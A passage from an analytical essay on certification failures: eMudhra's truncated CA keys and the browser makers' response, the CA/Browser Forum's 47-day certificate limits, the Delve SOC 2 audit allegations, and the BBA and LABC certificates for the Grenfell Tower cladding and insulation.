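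The private keys should have been numbers of about 116 digits, but ABP Live's *eMudhra Apologises For Weak Crypto Keys, Announces Independent Security Review* lists them as 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. Anyone can calculate a public key from its private key, but with normal keys nobody can work backwards. With keys this small, an attacker only has to calculate the public keys for the numbers 1 to 255 and see which ones match.

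eMudhra had generated strong keys in April 2025. Then its engineers' own Python script, which prepared the keys for transport to other sites, cut them short, as Mahadik (2026) reports in *eMudhra security incident*. The weak keys lasted 18 months despite what the company called two years of independent audits, according to NDTV's *eMudhra Security Lapse Raises Questions Over Audits, Cybersecurity Oversight*.

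There was also a public clue in June 2025, when another authority, Sectigo, reported that revocation lists from six eMudhra intermediates carried invalid signatures. eMudhra (2025) blamed an incorrect key configuration. It had probably signed the lists with the strong keys, while the published certificates matched the weak ones. Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, told NDTV that eMudhra then re-signed the lists with the weak keys. Sectigo's report stayed on Mozilla's public tracker for 16 months before anyone connected it to the weak keys.

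Once Wayne had, browser makers responded quickly. Chrome and Firefox blocked the intermediates the same day, Apple on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October. Mozilla protected Firefox users within three hours. The New Indian Express' *How a flaw in eMudhra's digital keys raised concerns over internet security* (2026) reports that Google found no website certificates from the weak keys in the public logs before it blocked them. That is good evidence that nobody had attacked browser users with certificates their browsers would accept. It is weaker evidence that users of other software weren't attacked, because much of that software doesn't require logging. Biometric Update's *eMudhra cryptographic failure raises questions about digital identity trust* quotes the researchers as saying they did not know whether attackers had targeted such programs. Many of these programs also ignore revocation,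 so each maker had to ship its own update.

eMudhra said the scripting flaw was its own and announced that it would leave the website certificate business, which brought in about 1% of its revenue. In November it revoked eight more key pairs that it had earlier described as unaffected, because it could not show that it had handled them according to its own rules.

### Certificates that last 47 days

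Since software so often misses a revocation, browser makers have pushed for certificates that expire sooner. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum adopted a proposal that cuts their maximum life in stages. It also limits how long an authority can rely on an old check that the applicant controls the address. Wilson (2025), in *Voting Period Begins*, set out the changes, and Encryption Consulting's *Stronger Security with TLS Certificates in 47-day Validity by 2029* gives the dates:

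| From | Longest life of a certificate | Oldest check an authority may reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

The two limits add up. Under the old rules, an authority could issue a 398-day certificate based on a 398-day-old check, so a browser might accept a claim last verified 796 days earlier. From 2029 the maximum will be 57 days, which also shortens the time that the previous owner of a domain name can hold a valid certificate for it after selling it.

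*Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3* (Zacharopoulos, 2025) reports that 25 of the 30 participating authorities voted in favour and none against. The Taiwanese authority TWCA abstained. In a statement reproduced in Helme's *shorter certificates are coming*, it accepted that shorter certificate lifetimes reduce risk but thought the step from 100 days to 47 too drastic, and warned that sites unable to automate renewal might give up encryption altogether. That is a reasonable worry for small sites, since renewing by hand every few weeks is impractical. Shorter lifetimes also do little against a stolen or guessable authority key, because an attacker who has one can sign a new certificate at any time.

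### Why the browser makers can repair the scheme

Audits caught none of the worst failures. A user in Iran exposed DigiNotar, Google exposed Symantec using the logs, and Wayne exposed eMudhra. The scheme recovered each time because browser makers could act on what outsiders found.

Browsers can be strict because, like EPA and unlike TRUSTe, they don't depend on fees from those they judge. A rejected authority's customers can also switch easily. Browsers accept certificates from any trusted authority for any site, so any other trusted authority can supply a replacement, though this also exposes every site to the weakest authority. Homeowners with Federal Pacific breakers, by contrast, had to have an electrician replace the panel.

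The browser makers also have a lot of evidence, because authorities must publicly report their own mistakes, with a timeline, a cause and a list of repairs. Mozilla (2025) counted roughly 160 such incidents in a year. That high number partly reflects how much the scheme discloses. The archive of Common Criteria certificates gives no reason when a certificate ends, so it would look cleaner however many mistakes the laboratories had made.

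### Four companies and no appeal

The same arrangement gives a few browser makers a great deal of power. Chrome alone accounts for about 65% of browser use, according to Focus Taiwan, so an authority that Google rejects has little to offer websites. The Forum votes on shared rules, but a browser maker can impose its own. In 2019 the authorities voted down a proposal to limit certificates to about a year, and in 2020 Apple introduced that limit for its own products anyway. That may help explain why no one voted against the 47-day limit.

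Chrome's policy also covers more than false certificates. Because a root must now serve websites only, companies can no longer use public certificates to identify client computers to a server, as Ristić explains in *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication*. From September 2027, Chrome will allow each authority only two active website roots, according to DigiCert. Both rules may make the system simpler and safer, but Google wrote them and enforces them. An authority that disagrees can argue on a public forum, and Dickson (2024), in *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, told Entrust that it might regain trust by changing. However, no independent body hears appeals. Energy Star's manufacturers made the same complaint about EPA, although EPA answered to Congress.

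Google also runs its own certificate authority, so it judges its competitors, but its latest decision suggests that it doesn't spare itself. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned, without naming the algorithms, that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* then announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting authorities' keys of a common type, P-256. Authorities had used such keys to sign 173 million of the 629 million certificates issued in November, according to Infobae's *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas web con ciertos certificados de seguridad* (2026), and Google's own authority was among the largest affected. Browser makers had to act on incomplete information, since Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* says that nobody had told Mozilla what the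 discoveries were. Google set the deadline without a vote and gave the industry just over three months to meet it.

Removals have also concentrated the business among fewer certifiers. Symantec's business went to DigiCert and Entrust's public certificate business to Sectigo, and Firmaprofesional now issues through DigiCert. Each removal therefore makes the remaining large certifiers larger and harder to remove. The browser makers blocked eMudhra's intermediate certificates in hours or days because few websites depended on them, whereas Symantec's customers needed 19 months.

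## SAS 70 and SOC 2: security reports that buyers demand

Browser makers can inspect almost every certificate an authority issues, because the logs are public. A company that hands its data to a software supplier usually gets a confidential report instead, signed by an accountant the supplier chose and paid. In the United States this is generally a SOC 2 report. No law requires one, but a young software company without one will struggle to sell to large firms.

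### From SAS 70 to SOC 2

The reports began as a way to save auditors work. When a company pays another firm to run its payroll, the company's financial auditor needs to know whether the payroll firm's figures are reliable. If the payroll firm has 500 clients, 500 auditors may want to inspect it. In 1992 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issued Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70, or SAS 70, which allowed one accountant to examine the payroll firm and write a report for all the others.

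SAS 70 had no list of security requirements. The examined firm set its own objectives, and the accountant reported on whether its controls (procedures such as requiring two people to approve a payment) met them. Data centres and software companies nevertheless advertised themselves as "SAS 70 certified", and many customers took that as evidence of good security. A report could be favourable without covering the risk the customer cared about.

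The AICPA introduced SOC reports in 2011. SOC 1 kept SAS 70's original purpose of covering controls that affect clients' financial reporting, which matter to companies under laws such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, according to TXCPA's *Enhancing the Value of SOC Reports During a Pandemic* (2021). SOC 2 covers what the SAS 70 advertisements had implied. An accountant judges the company's controls against published criteria for security and, optionally, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

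The new report, SOC 2, had real security criteria, but sellers kept misrepresenting it in their advertising. Vendors now promise "SOC 2 compliance", a term that the Journal of Accountancy says accountants never use in these examinations.

### What the report contains

A SOC 2 report has a standard structure. An anonymous critic of the compliance-software company Delve, DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, sets out who is supposed to write each part:

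| Section | Contents | Author |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The opinion on whether the controls meet the criteria | Accountant |
| 2 | A signed assertion that the company's statements are accurate | Company |
| 3 | A description of the company, its systems and its security measures | Company |
| 4 | The list of controls, with the test of each control and its result | Company lists the controls, accountant writes the tests and results |
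| 5 | Anything else, such as an explanation of why a control failed | Company |

Much of the document is therefore self-declaration. If the company describes a security measure in section 3 but leaves it off the list in section 4, the accountant may never test it.

There are two types of report. For a Type I report, the accountant judges whether the controls are suitably designed on a given date. For a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, often several months. Suppose a company's rule is that departing employees lose their access within a day. For a Type I report, the accountant judges whether the rule is suitable. For a Type II report, the accountant also picks some of the people who left during the period and checks when their access ended.

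A company seeking a SOC 2 report chooses the accountant, the product, the period, its controls and any categories beyond security. The AICPA lists points to consider under each criterion, but a company need not address them all. The company and its auditor decide together whether the controls materially meet the criteria (Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*). Like a buyer of a Common Criteria product, the customer has to read the document to learn what the supplier promised. Common Criteria documents are public, but a SOC 2 report is only for specified parties who know enough about the service to understand it.

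A failed test doesn't prevent a company from getting a report. The accountant records an exception, and gives a qualified opinion if the failures are serious enough. A customer who asks only whether a supplier has a report therefore misses most of what the accountant found.

### Who checks the accountants

In most American states, only a licensed accounting firm may carry out these examinations. Firms in the AICPA's peer review programme must have another accountant review their auditing work every three years, according to the *Peer Review Summary* (AICPA, 2025). The reviewer examines the firm's quality system and the files of some past engagements.

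Peer review suits a firm that produces a modest number of individual reports. It works badly for a firm that issues the same report many times, because a reviewer who reads one file can't tell that a hundred others match it. The AICPA conceded in 2026 that reviewing one SOC 2 file is often not enough. It had a check on reviewers, called enhanced oversight, in which an expert repeats part of a reviewer's work. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) says this has improved both firms and reviewers since the mid-2010s, but it gives no figures, and the AICPA publishes the journal.

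### How purchasing departments made it close to compulsory

A bank with a thousand suppliers cannot inspect them all, but it can require a SOC 2 report from each as a condition of the contract. Suppliers then have to get one whatever they think of it. *AICPA Emphasizes Auditor Independence in the SOC 2 Industry*, by the accounting firm Sensiba, attributes the rapid growth in demand to cloud computing, outsourcing and companies' increasing attention to vendor risk. According to DeepDelver, customers expect practically every technology company that sells to large firms to have had an audit in the past year.

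Sellers of compliance software use this pressure in their advertising. In June 2026 one of them, Scytale, sent an LED truck around New York during a technology conference (Constantin, 2026, *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing deals*). Its message was that your prospect has just asked for SOC 2 and you don't have it. The article itself reads like an advertisement, but Scytale probably wouldn't have paid for the campaign if startups didn't recognise the problem.

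UL's label also became necessary in practice, but the insurers behind it lost money when a bad product passed. A purchasing officer who files a SOC 2 report has followed the rules even if the supplier later leaks the data. DeepDelver says quite a few large customers never opened the report or the supplier's security web page, and "just tick some internal box and move on". Others asked for the underlying evidence, such as the results of a penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break into the supplier's systems. DeepDelver's company could not provide that evidence and lost several deals.

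Careful buyers can therefore cost a weak supplier money. But when nearly every supplier must have a report, how much buyers learn from it depends on how strict the auditors are, as with UL's label.

### Software that collects the evidence

Preparing for an audit used to mean gathering dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets for the accountant. Software can now connect to a company's systems, collect the evidence automatically and keep it up to date. The accountants who spoke to the Journal of Accountancy agreed that this saved time. Dozens of vendors sell such tools, and some promise results in weeks or even hours.

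Most of these vendors are not accounting firms, so they can't sign the reports. Many have built networks of firms that do, often small and sometimes with overseas operations. Some vendors' marketing refers to thousands of reports a year. An auditor in such a network relies on the vendor for clients, and the vendor has already told those clients that the process will be quick and painless. A strict auditor risks losing all the clients the vendor sends, whereas in an ordinary issuer-pays arrangement it would risk losing only one.

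The contracts can make this worse. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) lists terms that threaten an auditor's independence:

- The vendor sells a package that includes the examination and sets the auditor's fee.
- The vendor imposes a deadline, whatever the auditor thinks the work requires.
- The vendor may observe the audit or sit in on the auditor's discussions with the client.
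- The auditor has to pay the vendor for access to the evidence.
- Neither side may disparage the other, which could stop the auditor from telling the client about problems with the tool.

Prices have fallen, though the most specific figures come from one customer. DeepDelver says Delve first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2, then dropped to $6,000 when the customer mentioned a competitor. The lower price also covered certification to ISO 27001, an international security standard, and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the test, that would have been only $30 an hour. DeepDelver says the test never took place and that Delve told the company an automated scan was enough. A director of one of the audit firms later offered to arrange both audits for less than $2,000.

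A low price doesn't prove that an audit is bad, since software can remove a lot of clerical work, but it risks removing the auditor's judgement too. In February 2026, a month before the Delve allegations, Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman told the Journal of Accountancy that some firms' reports were templates. "You can compare any five of their reports, and they're all exactly the same", he said, apart from the client's logo. O'Brien had an interest in saying this, because Schellman competes with the cheap firms. The vendors answered that their tools made SOC 2 more accessible and efficient.

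### The leaked Delve reports

Delve was a fast-growing vendor in this market. Two MIT dropouts founded it in 2023 with backing from the startup accelerator Y Combinator, and Delve raised $32 million in July 2025. It promised to use AI to make companies compliant within days, and said in 2026 that it had more than 1,700 customers.

In December 2025 an anonymous sender emailed hundreds of those customers to say that a Delve spreadsheet with links to their confidential draft reports had been open to the public. In March 2026 DeepDelver, who claimed to work for one customer and to have investigated with people at others, published an analysis of the leaked files. DeepDelver accused Delve of writing the auditors' conclusions itself and having cooperative audit firms sign them.

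The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports. DeepDelver searched them for sentences from Delve's template. One about security software on staff computers appeared in 493 reports, and one with a grammatical mistake appeared in 492. DeepDelver didn't compare whole documents in this search, so the result doesn't prove that 493 reports were nearly identical. It does show that almost all of them came from one template, including the section in which each company is supposed to describe itself. Shared wording there is careless, and it is false wherever a company lacks the software, but it isn't necessarily the auditor's fault.

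The results of the auditors' tests are harder to excuse. Of the 494 reports, 259 were Type II, and all of these recorded that the auditor could not test the company's response to security incidents because none had occurred. They also all recorded that no customer had left and that there had been no significant change in staff or responsibilities.

The incident finding is the weakest of the three, although it gets the most attention. If each company had an independent 1% chance of a reportable incident during its period, all 259 would escape about 7% of the time. It is much harder to believe that none of them lost a customer. If each had even a 5% chance of losing one, again independently, the probability that none did would be about one in 600,000. The incident sentence also lacked the same word in every report ("because there no security incidents"). The reports also said that the cyber-insurance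 control could not be tested because there had been no incidents, although an auditor can test it by asking to see the policy.

DeepDelver's main evidence that Delve wrote the conclusions in advance is a set of unfinished drafts. Some clients had not yet supplied a company description, a network diagram or a signature, yet their drafts already contained the auditor's opinion, tests and results. Rows of the spreadsheet filled with random letters such as "sdf" had produced reports about companies called "sdf". One draft had one audit firm's name on the cover and another firm's licence number under the opinion.

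These were drafts, and an auditor could have done the tests afterwards and corrected the text. But DeepDelver compared drafts with the published reports of clients, including the payments company Ziina, and found no difference except the auditor's digital signature.

DeepDelver also says that the auditor reported tests that could not have happened. In the company's own report, the auditor recorded inspecting evidence of regular board meetings and checking a sample of new contractors. According to DeepDelver, the company had never held a real board meeting and had no contractors. Delve had supplied ready-made minutes, so an honest auditor could have been fooled about the meetings, but could not have sampled contractors who didn't exist. If true, this is the most damaging allegation, but it rests on the word of an anonymous author.

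That author's company had adopted security policies it knew to be inaccurate, and had sent customers false answers that Delve's software generated for security questionnaires. "We kept our mouths shut", DeepDelver wrote. The admission makes the account of how the process worked more believable because it embarrasses the author, but the company's conduct also gives the author a reason to blame Delve.

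Using a different auditor didn't solve every problem. DeepDelver obtained Prescient Assurance's report on Lovable, an AI coding company, and judged that its tests were specific to Lovable. But the report's description still contained Delve's standard text, including claims about secure remote access that the auditor had not tested. A customer who read only the description would have assumed those claims were verified.

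### Delve's denials

Delve denied the allegations within days. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* said that the company does not issue reports. By Delve's account, it gave auditors access to the evidence and provided "a draft report for customers to edit", and licensed auditors then tested the controls independently and issued the final version. Delve also said that the templates came from auditors, that reports based on the same criteria were bound to overlap, and that the ready-made minutes were only starting points.

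Shared criteria explain why many companies had the same controls, but not why 259 auditor's results were the same, down to a missing word. Delve and DeepDelver agree that a draft existed before the testing stage, but disagree about whether the auditors then did any tests. The auditors' working papers would settle this, but such papers are normally confidential. Even if Delve was right that the auditors were responsible, its customers were hardly better off, since most had used an auditor that Delve supplied. DeepDelver estimated that two firms had handled more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months.

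Delve's second reply was more apologetic. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, its chief executive, Kaushik, wrote that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, and said Delve was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards and had halted "any automation that interacts with audit workflows". He still rejected the accusations, and blamed an attacker who he said had bought Delve's service under false pretences and stolen its data. How DeepDelver got the files doesn't change what the reports contain, though it may matter in court. Delve had confirmed in December that a document with links to draft reports had been open to the public.

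Y Combinator parted ways with Delve in April, according to Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve*. Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, said it had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down (Hills). The decision was a judgement by an investor with a reputation to protect and did not establish that Delve had committed fraud.

### What the AICPA did before and after

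Accountants had been worried about SOC 2 tools for years. Moss Adams' *Understanding Various SOC 2 Tools* (2021) advised companies to check whether a tool produced "canned controls" or controls suited to their own risks. In June 2022 the AICPA's ethics podcast, Ethically Speaking, discussed the pitfalls of SOC 2 reporting (*Timely advice for avoiding pitfalls of SOC 2® reporting*). The AICPA also warned that some tool vendors' websites listed auditors that did not appear to be licensed accounting firms (Grant Thornton's *What businesses need to know about SOC 2 developments*). By February 2026 the AICPA was considering a SOC Quality Center that would give participating firms a badge.

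All of this was advice or exploration. After DeepDelver's post, the AICPA announced that it was looking into allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor (AICPA's *System and Organization Controls*). It gave no findings, but promised to act against members who had broken professional standards and to refer unlicensed firms to state regulators.

The AICPA also changed peer review. In May 2026 it told reviewers to ask how a firm uses outside software, whether its timelines are reasonable and whether it tailors each examination. If the answers are worrying, the reviewer should take several SOC 2 engagements, often about five, from different partners and compare them with one another and with the previous year's reports. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes or tests suggest that the work doesn't meet professional standards. The firm is then more likely to fail part of its review and have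 to change its system or pay for outside checks. From 1 June, AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of scheduled reviews early and help them choose engagements.

Comparing five reports takes little effort and is well suited to detecting the alleged fraud. If the leaked reports are representative, almost any five would have exposed the shared template. But a firm that expects the comparison can use software to vary the wording, and a reviewer looking for repeated text would then need to examine the evidence behind the reports. The three-year cycle also gives a new firm a long time to sign reports before anyone compares them.

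The AICPA's powers are limited too. It can discipline its members, but a software vendor is not one, and an auditor without a licence has little reason to fear peer review. The accountant Blake Oliver criticised the AICPA for not policing the use of its own logo (Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*). The AICPA has no equivalent of a browser's list of trusted authorities, so it cannot invalidate all of a firm's reports at once by removing the firm. Each buyer has to find out for itself that a report is worthless and decide what to do.

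The AICPA has since proposed updating the SOC 2 criteria and is taking comments until mid-January 2027. KPMG expects the changes to simplify the criteria and take account of AI, which AIUC-1 also covers. Better criteria would not have prevented the problem DeepDelver describes, because the complaint was that nobody had applied the existing ones.

### Whether buyers became more careful

Delve's customers reacted first. Lovable and the AI companies Wispr Flow and 11x announced they were moving to rival platforms, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. These companies sell software and needed a report their customers would accept. Their departure suggests that a Delve report had become a liability, but it is only weak evidence of how carefully anyone reads the replacement.

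Corporate Compliance Insights reports that people who manage vendor risk immediately responded by requiring companies with Delve documents to seek independent verification. That response concerned one vendor's reports, while lawyers and security specialists gave advice about all reports. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, an article by a law firm, told buyers to check what a report covers, when the tests took place and who performed the audit, and to be curious when hundreds of organisations report no incidents. This advice suggests that many buyers had not been asking such questions, but it doesn't show that they started.

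Demand for the report itself seems to have survived the allegations. Less than three months later, Scytale was using a truck ad to tell startups that they needed SOC 2, which would have made little sense if buyers had stopped relying on the report.

### Acceptance before scrutiny

Buyers treated accountants' SAS 70 reports as proof of security before there was a report designed for that purpose. They then routinely required SOC 2 reports from vendors while the main outside check on those reports was a review every three years. In 2026, fifteen years after SOC reports began, the AICPA told peer reviewers to compare reports with one another. On this evidence, wide acceptance came before serious scrutiny.

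Two facts complicate that. Some buyers were scrutinising individual suppliers all along, and DeepDelver's company lost deals as a result. The profession had also identified the weakness by 2021 or 2022, so the delay was in acting on warnings. Demand may even have created the problem, because it was worth building an industry to supply the report quickly and cheaply only after buyers had made it a condition of sale.

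Confidentiality also helped delay scrutiny. Edelman could test TRUSTe because anyone could see which websites displayed the seal and how they behaved. Outsiders can't normally collect SOC 2 reports, and 494 of them could be compared only after a leak. A large buyer, such as a bank that holds reports from hundreds of suppliers, could search them for repeated sentences in an afternoon, without waiting for the AICPA or another leak.

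## Grenfell Tower: certificates for cladding and insulation that were wrong

On 14 June 2017 a fire killed 72 people at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London. A recent refurbishment had covered the building in aluminium panels and two kinds of insulation, and the fire spread through them. All three products had certificates from bodies that the building industry trusted.

A public inquiry under Sir Martin Moore-Bick, a retired judge, published its final report in September 2024. One volume, *The testing and marketing of key products* (Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan, 2024), traces how the manufacturers obtained the certificates. The Inquiry had the manufacturers' internal emails, so outsiders can see what the companies knew when they dealt with the certifiers. Nobody has been able to do this with Delve's auditors. Three witnesses from Arconic, the French company that made the panels,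 refused to testify in person, so for them the Inquiry relied on emails and written statements.

### The certifiers and the 18-metre rule

The British Board of Agrément (BBA) assesses building products for manufacturers, who pay for its certificates. It reviews each certificate at least every three years and usually inspects the factory every six months.

Local Authority Building Control (LABC) represents the council departments that check building work in England and Wales. It began issuing certificates so that councils would not each have to assess the same product, and under its manual, councils were expected to accept them without further checks. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), the national accreditation body, had accredited the BBA.

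Government guidance set stricter fire rules for buildings over 18 metres tall. The outer panels needed either a British rating called Class 0 or at least Class B in the European system, which runs from A1, for products that don't burn, down to F. Insulation had to be "of limited combustibility". A builder could use insulation that burned more easily only if a complete wall containing it had passed a large fire test. The pass covered only that combination of panels, insulation, fixings and fire barriers.

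### Reynobond panels and the test Arconic withheld

Arconic's Reynobond panels had a 3 mm core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily, between two thin sheets of aluminium. Builders could rivet the panels flat to a frame or, as at Grenfell Tower, use cassettes, which are panels folded into shallow trays and hung on hidden rails.

A French laboratory tested the riveted and cassette forms of the panel for Arconic in December 2004. The riveted panel achieved Class B, although Claude Wehrle, who handled fire certification at Arconic, later wrote that the company got this result by "arranging" the system to pass. The laboratory stopped the cassette test after 850 seconds because the panel was releasing too much heat. Arconic decided the cassette result was a fluke, did not repeat the test for years, and told customers that both forms were Class B.

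Arconic wanted to sell to British housing projects, which, according to its sales manager, always required a BBA certificate. The company suggested that the BBA certify the panels without tying them to a method of fixing, and the BBA agreed. When the BBA asked for fire results for the standard polyethylene panel in 2007, Wehrle sent the result for riveted panels, calling it "the fire reaction certificate for our product Reynobond PE". He did not mention the test of cassette panels, although Arconic's contract required it to disclose its test data.

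The BBA could have spotted the gap anyway, because the laboratory had stated in its report that the Class B result applied only to riveted panels. The BBA's project manager thought how the panel was fixed was irrelevant, since he was assessing it as it left the factory. The BBA's January 2008 certificate covered both forms without distinguishing between them. The BBA also wrote that the panels "may be regarded as having a Class 0 surface", when it had Class 0 test results only for a different version with a fire-retardant core. Wehrle reviewed the drafts at least three times and asked for particular wording, which the BBA accepted each time.

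Arconic's later tests made the certificate steadily less accurate:

| Tests | Riveted panels | Cassette panels | What Arconic told the BBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Class B | Stopped early, no class | The riveted result only |
| 2010–2011 | Class B | Stopped early, then Class E after a smaller test | Nothing |
| 2013 | Class C | Stopped early, Class E | Nothing |
| 2014 | Class C | Class E | Nothing |
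| 2015 | Class C | Class E | Nothing |

In 2010 Wehrle told colleagues at Arconic that they had to keep the cassette's failure to reach Class B "VERY CONFIDENTIAL!!!!"

The BBA's reviews should have uncovered the results. In 2011 it asked Arconic for a set of documents, none of them about new fire tests, and renewed the certificate when Arconic sent them. In the next review, which began in October 2013, BBA staff wrote to Arconic at least twelve times and got almost nothing useful. The job then passed to a new employee with no background in cladding or fire regulations. In January 2015 the BBA completed the review using Arconic's website and brochures, a decision the Inquiry called "inexplicable". The BBA could have suspended the certificate, but at the time it did not do that when clients failed to answer.

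By then the certificate had reached the people refurbishing Grenfell Tower. In February 2014 Wehrle told Arconic's sales staff that all the polyethylene panels were now Class E. In April Deborah French, the British sales representative, sent the unchanged BBA certificate to Harley, the cladding contractor, which passed it on to the main contractor and the architects. A designer reading it would have concluded that the panels behaved the same in a fire however builders fixed them. French told the Inquiry that she did not think about the height of the buildings she supplied, and it was enough for her that the product had a BBA certificate.

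The BBA did not check the certificate properly even after the fire. Seven weeks later it reissued the certificate, still giving Class B for the polyethylene panel. In early 2018 a BBC journalist gave the BBA test reports showing lower classes, and that November the BBA learned of the 2004 cassette test from an expert's report to the Inquiry. It withdrew the certificate in March 2019.

### Kingspan K15: one certificate as evidence for another

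Only about 5% of the tower's insulation was K15, a foam board made by Kingspan. Its certificates still matter because LABC based its own on the BBA's, and because their success drew the company that made most of the other insulation into the same market.

Kingspan's K15 insulation is combustible. In May 2005 a wall containing it passed the large fire test at the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory. The wall had masonry behind the insulation and, in front, cement-based boards that nobody would use as cladding on a real building. Kingspan's technical staff knew the result applied only to that wall, but the company advertised K15 itself as suitable above 18 metres. In 2006 it changed the foam's chemistry and perforated its foil facing. Four walls containing the new K15 failed the large test in 2007 and 2008. Ivor Meredith, who ran Kingspan's testing, described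 the first failure as a "raging inferno".

Kingspan told the BBA neither about the new formula nor about the failures. The BBA's first draft still limited K15 to buildings of up to 18 metres, which Meredith told colleagues would be a "disaster". The limit disappeared after Kingspan objected. In the certificate it issued in October 2008, the BBA instead:

- gave K15 a Class 0 rating without any test of the product on sale, using text from a Kingspan brochure;
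- stated that K15 itself met the criteria for the large test, which apply only to whole walls;
- told readers to ask Kingspan for advice about buildings over 18 metres.

Designers with safety questions therefore had to ask the seller. Kingspan almost always answered that K15 was suitable and cited the BBA certificate in support.

Within two months the BBA had received complaints about the wording and proposed adding that the test covered one construction on masonry walls. Philip Heath, Kingspan's technical manager, told his staff, "Let the file gather dust, guys." BBA witnesses thought the amended certificate finally came out in July 2013.

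Meanwhile Kingspan had applied to LABC, which passed the assessment to Herefordshire council because the factory was nearby. David Jones, the council officer who was given the assessment, had no training in fire testing, and his county had no buildings over 18 metres. He told the Inquiry that someone at LABC had assured him he could take the BBA certificate at face value. LABC disputed this, but the Inquiry believed him. Jones met Kingspan's managers, read the BBA certificate and a sales brochure, and copied the list of fire tests from the certificate without reading the test reports.

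In LABC's certificate of May 2009, Jones went further than the BBA had, writing that K15 "can be considered a material of limited combustibility" and was suitable above 18 metres. When a group of officers from other councils did a second check of the certificate, they asked only why LABC was approving a single product as a "system".

Heath called the certificate "GOLD". He ordered an end to large fire tests of K15 and said Kingspan would rely on the certificate "until we are challenged". By August 2009, Meredith was reporting that questions about K15 on tall buildings had stopped.

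A few people challenged the claim. Larry Cody, a director of the rival insulation maker Rockwool, wrote to LABC in September 2009 that it was wrong and that lives were at stake. Five months later Barry Turner, LABC's technical director, replied that he would not discuss the matter with a competitor. Energy Star's officials had accepted complaints from competitors, which is how they caught LG's mislabelled refrigerators.

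The façade consultancy Wintech and NHBC, the largest private building inspection body, also repeatedly asked Kingspan for test data. In December 2013 the BBA finally made clear that the test covered only one construction. LABC kept extending its own certificate through autumn 2014, although Kingspan had not produced the missing evidence. An LABC manager was also preparing a quotation to certify up to 30 other Kingspan products.

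### Celotex RS5000 and the hidden boards

Most of the insulation on the tower was RS5000, a combustible foam made by Celotex. The company had been losing sales to Kingspan's K15 and gave Jonathan Roper, a recent business graduate, the job of catching up. In November 2013 he told his manager that many architects did not understand the rules for tall buildings. Roper thought that only a building control officer might object to the insulation, and that Kingspan had dealt with that risk through the wording of its BBA and LABC certificates. He wrote that selling insulation honestly would require "a complete re-education of the market".

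Celotex's first test wall failed in February 2014, when flames rose over the top after 26 minutes. A second wall passed in May, but Celotex had put fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards at critical points. It did not mention the boards in its marketing and launched RS5000 that August as "acceptable for use in buildings above 18 metres in height". LABC certified the product. The Inquiry held that LABC must take its "share of the blame" over both RS5000 and K15, according to Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for 'systematic dishonesty' by inquiry report*.

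A certifier might have missed the hidden boards, just as UL's inspectors missed the remote control that tripped Federal Pacific's breakers. But it could have found the other mistake by checking the government's guidance. Celotex was presenting a test of a whole wall as a test of its insulation board, and LABC had received an objection that summer to the same mistake with K15.

### Fees, expertise and accreditation

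According to Scottish Construction Now's *Grenfell*, the Inquiry concluded that the dishonest strategies of Arconic and Kingspan succeeded "in a large measure" because the BBA, LABC and UKAS were incompetent and lacked independence. It criticised the BBA for an "ingrained willingness to accommodate customers".

Commercial pressure was clearest at LABC. In December 2014, after Meredith's warning, an LABC employee worried that delaying the new K15 certificate would lose Kingspan's business. Jones said that councils also felt pressure to be flexible about the guidance to win work. Researchers have studied this kind of pressure in experiments on auditors paid by those they audit.

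Fees explain only part of what went wrong. The BBA employees who wrote to Arconic a dozen times were not trying to please it, but they had a backlog of reviews and no practice of penalizing companies that didn't reply. The Inquiry also found that, from the first assessment of Reynobond until the disaster, nobody at the BBA had expertise in how materials react to fire. A better-trained reader would have seen that the Class B report covered only riveted panels and that no test supported K15's Class 0 rating.

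UKAS was supposed to find such weaknesses, but the Inquiry found that it did not monitor or supervise the certifiers adequately, according to a summary by the law firm Beale & Co. One of those certifiers, the BBA, had no agreed plan for checking Arconic's factory until 2015, and for seven years Arconic had given it no confirmation of how Reynobond performed.

Accreditation also discouraged others from checking products themselves. LABC told assessors in its manual that certificates from UKAS-accredited bodies, such as the BBA, were likely to be satisfactory. UKAS's accreditation of the BBA was therefore one of LABC's reasons for not examining K15 itself.

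The bodies and companies accepted some of this criticism. John Albon of the BBA called the Class 0 wording for Reynobond "poor", but argued that anyone who read the whole certificate would see that the BBA had no Class 0 test of the polyethylene panel. LABC admitted that its K15 wording was technically incorrect and that Turner's reply to Cody was inexcusable. Arconic argued that designers were responsible for choosing suitable products. The Inquiry partly agreed, but said designers needed the information Arconic had withheld.

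Kingspan admitted "wholly unacceptable historical failings" in its British insulation business, according to Shares Magazine's *Kingspan claims vindication with latest Grenfell Inquiry report*. On its website, Kingspan stresses that builders used its K15 insulation on the tower without its knowledge, and that the Inquiry found the cladding panels were the principal reason the fire spread so fast. Both points are correct, but neither excuses how Kingspan obtained its certificates.

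### Why a trusted certificate did more harm

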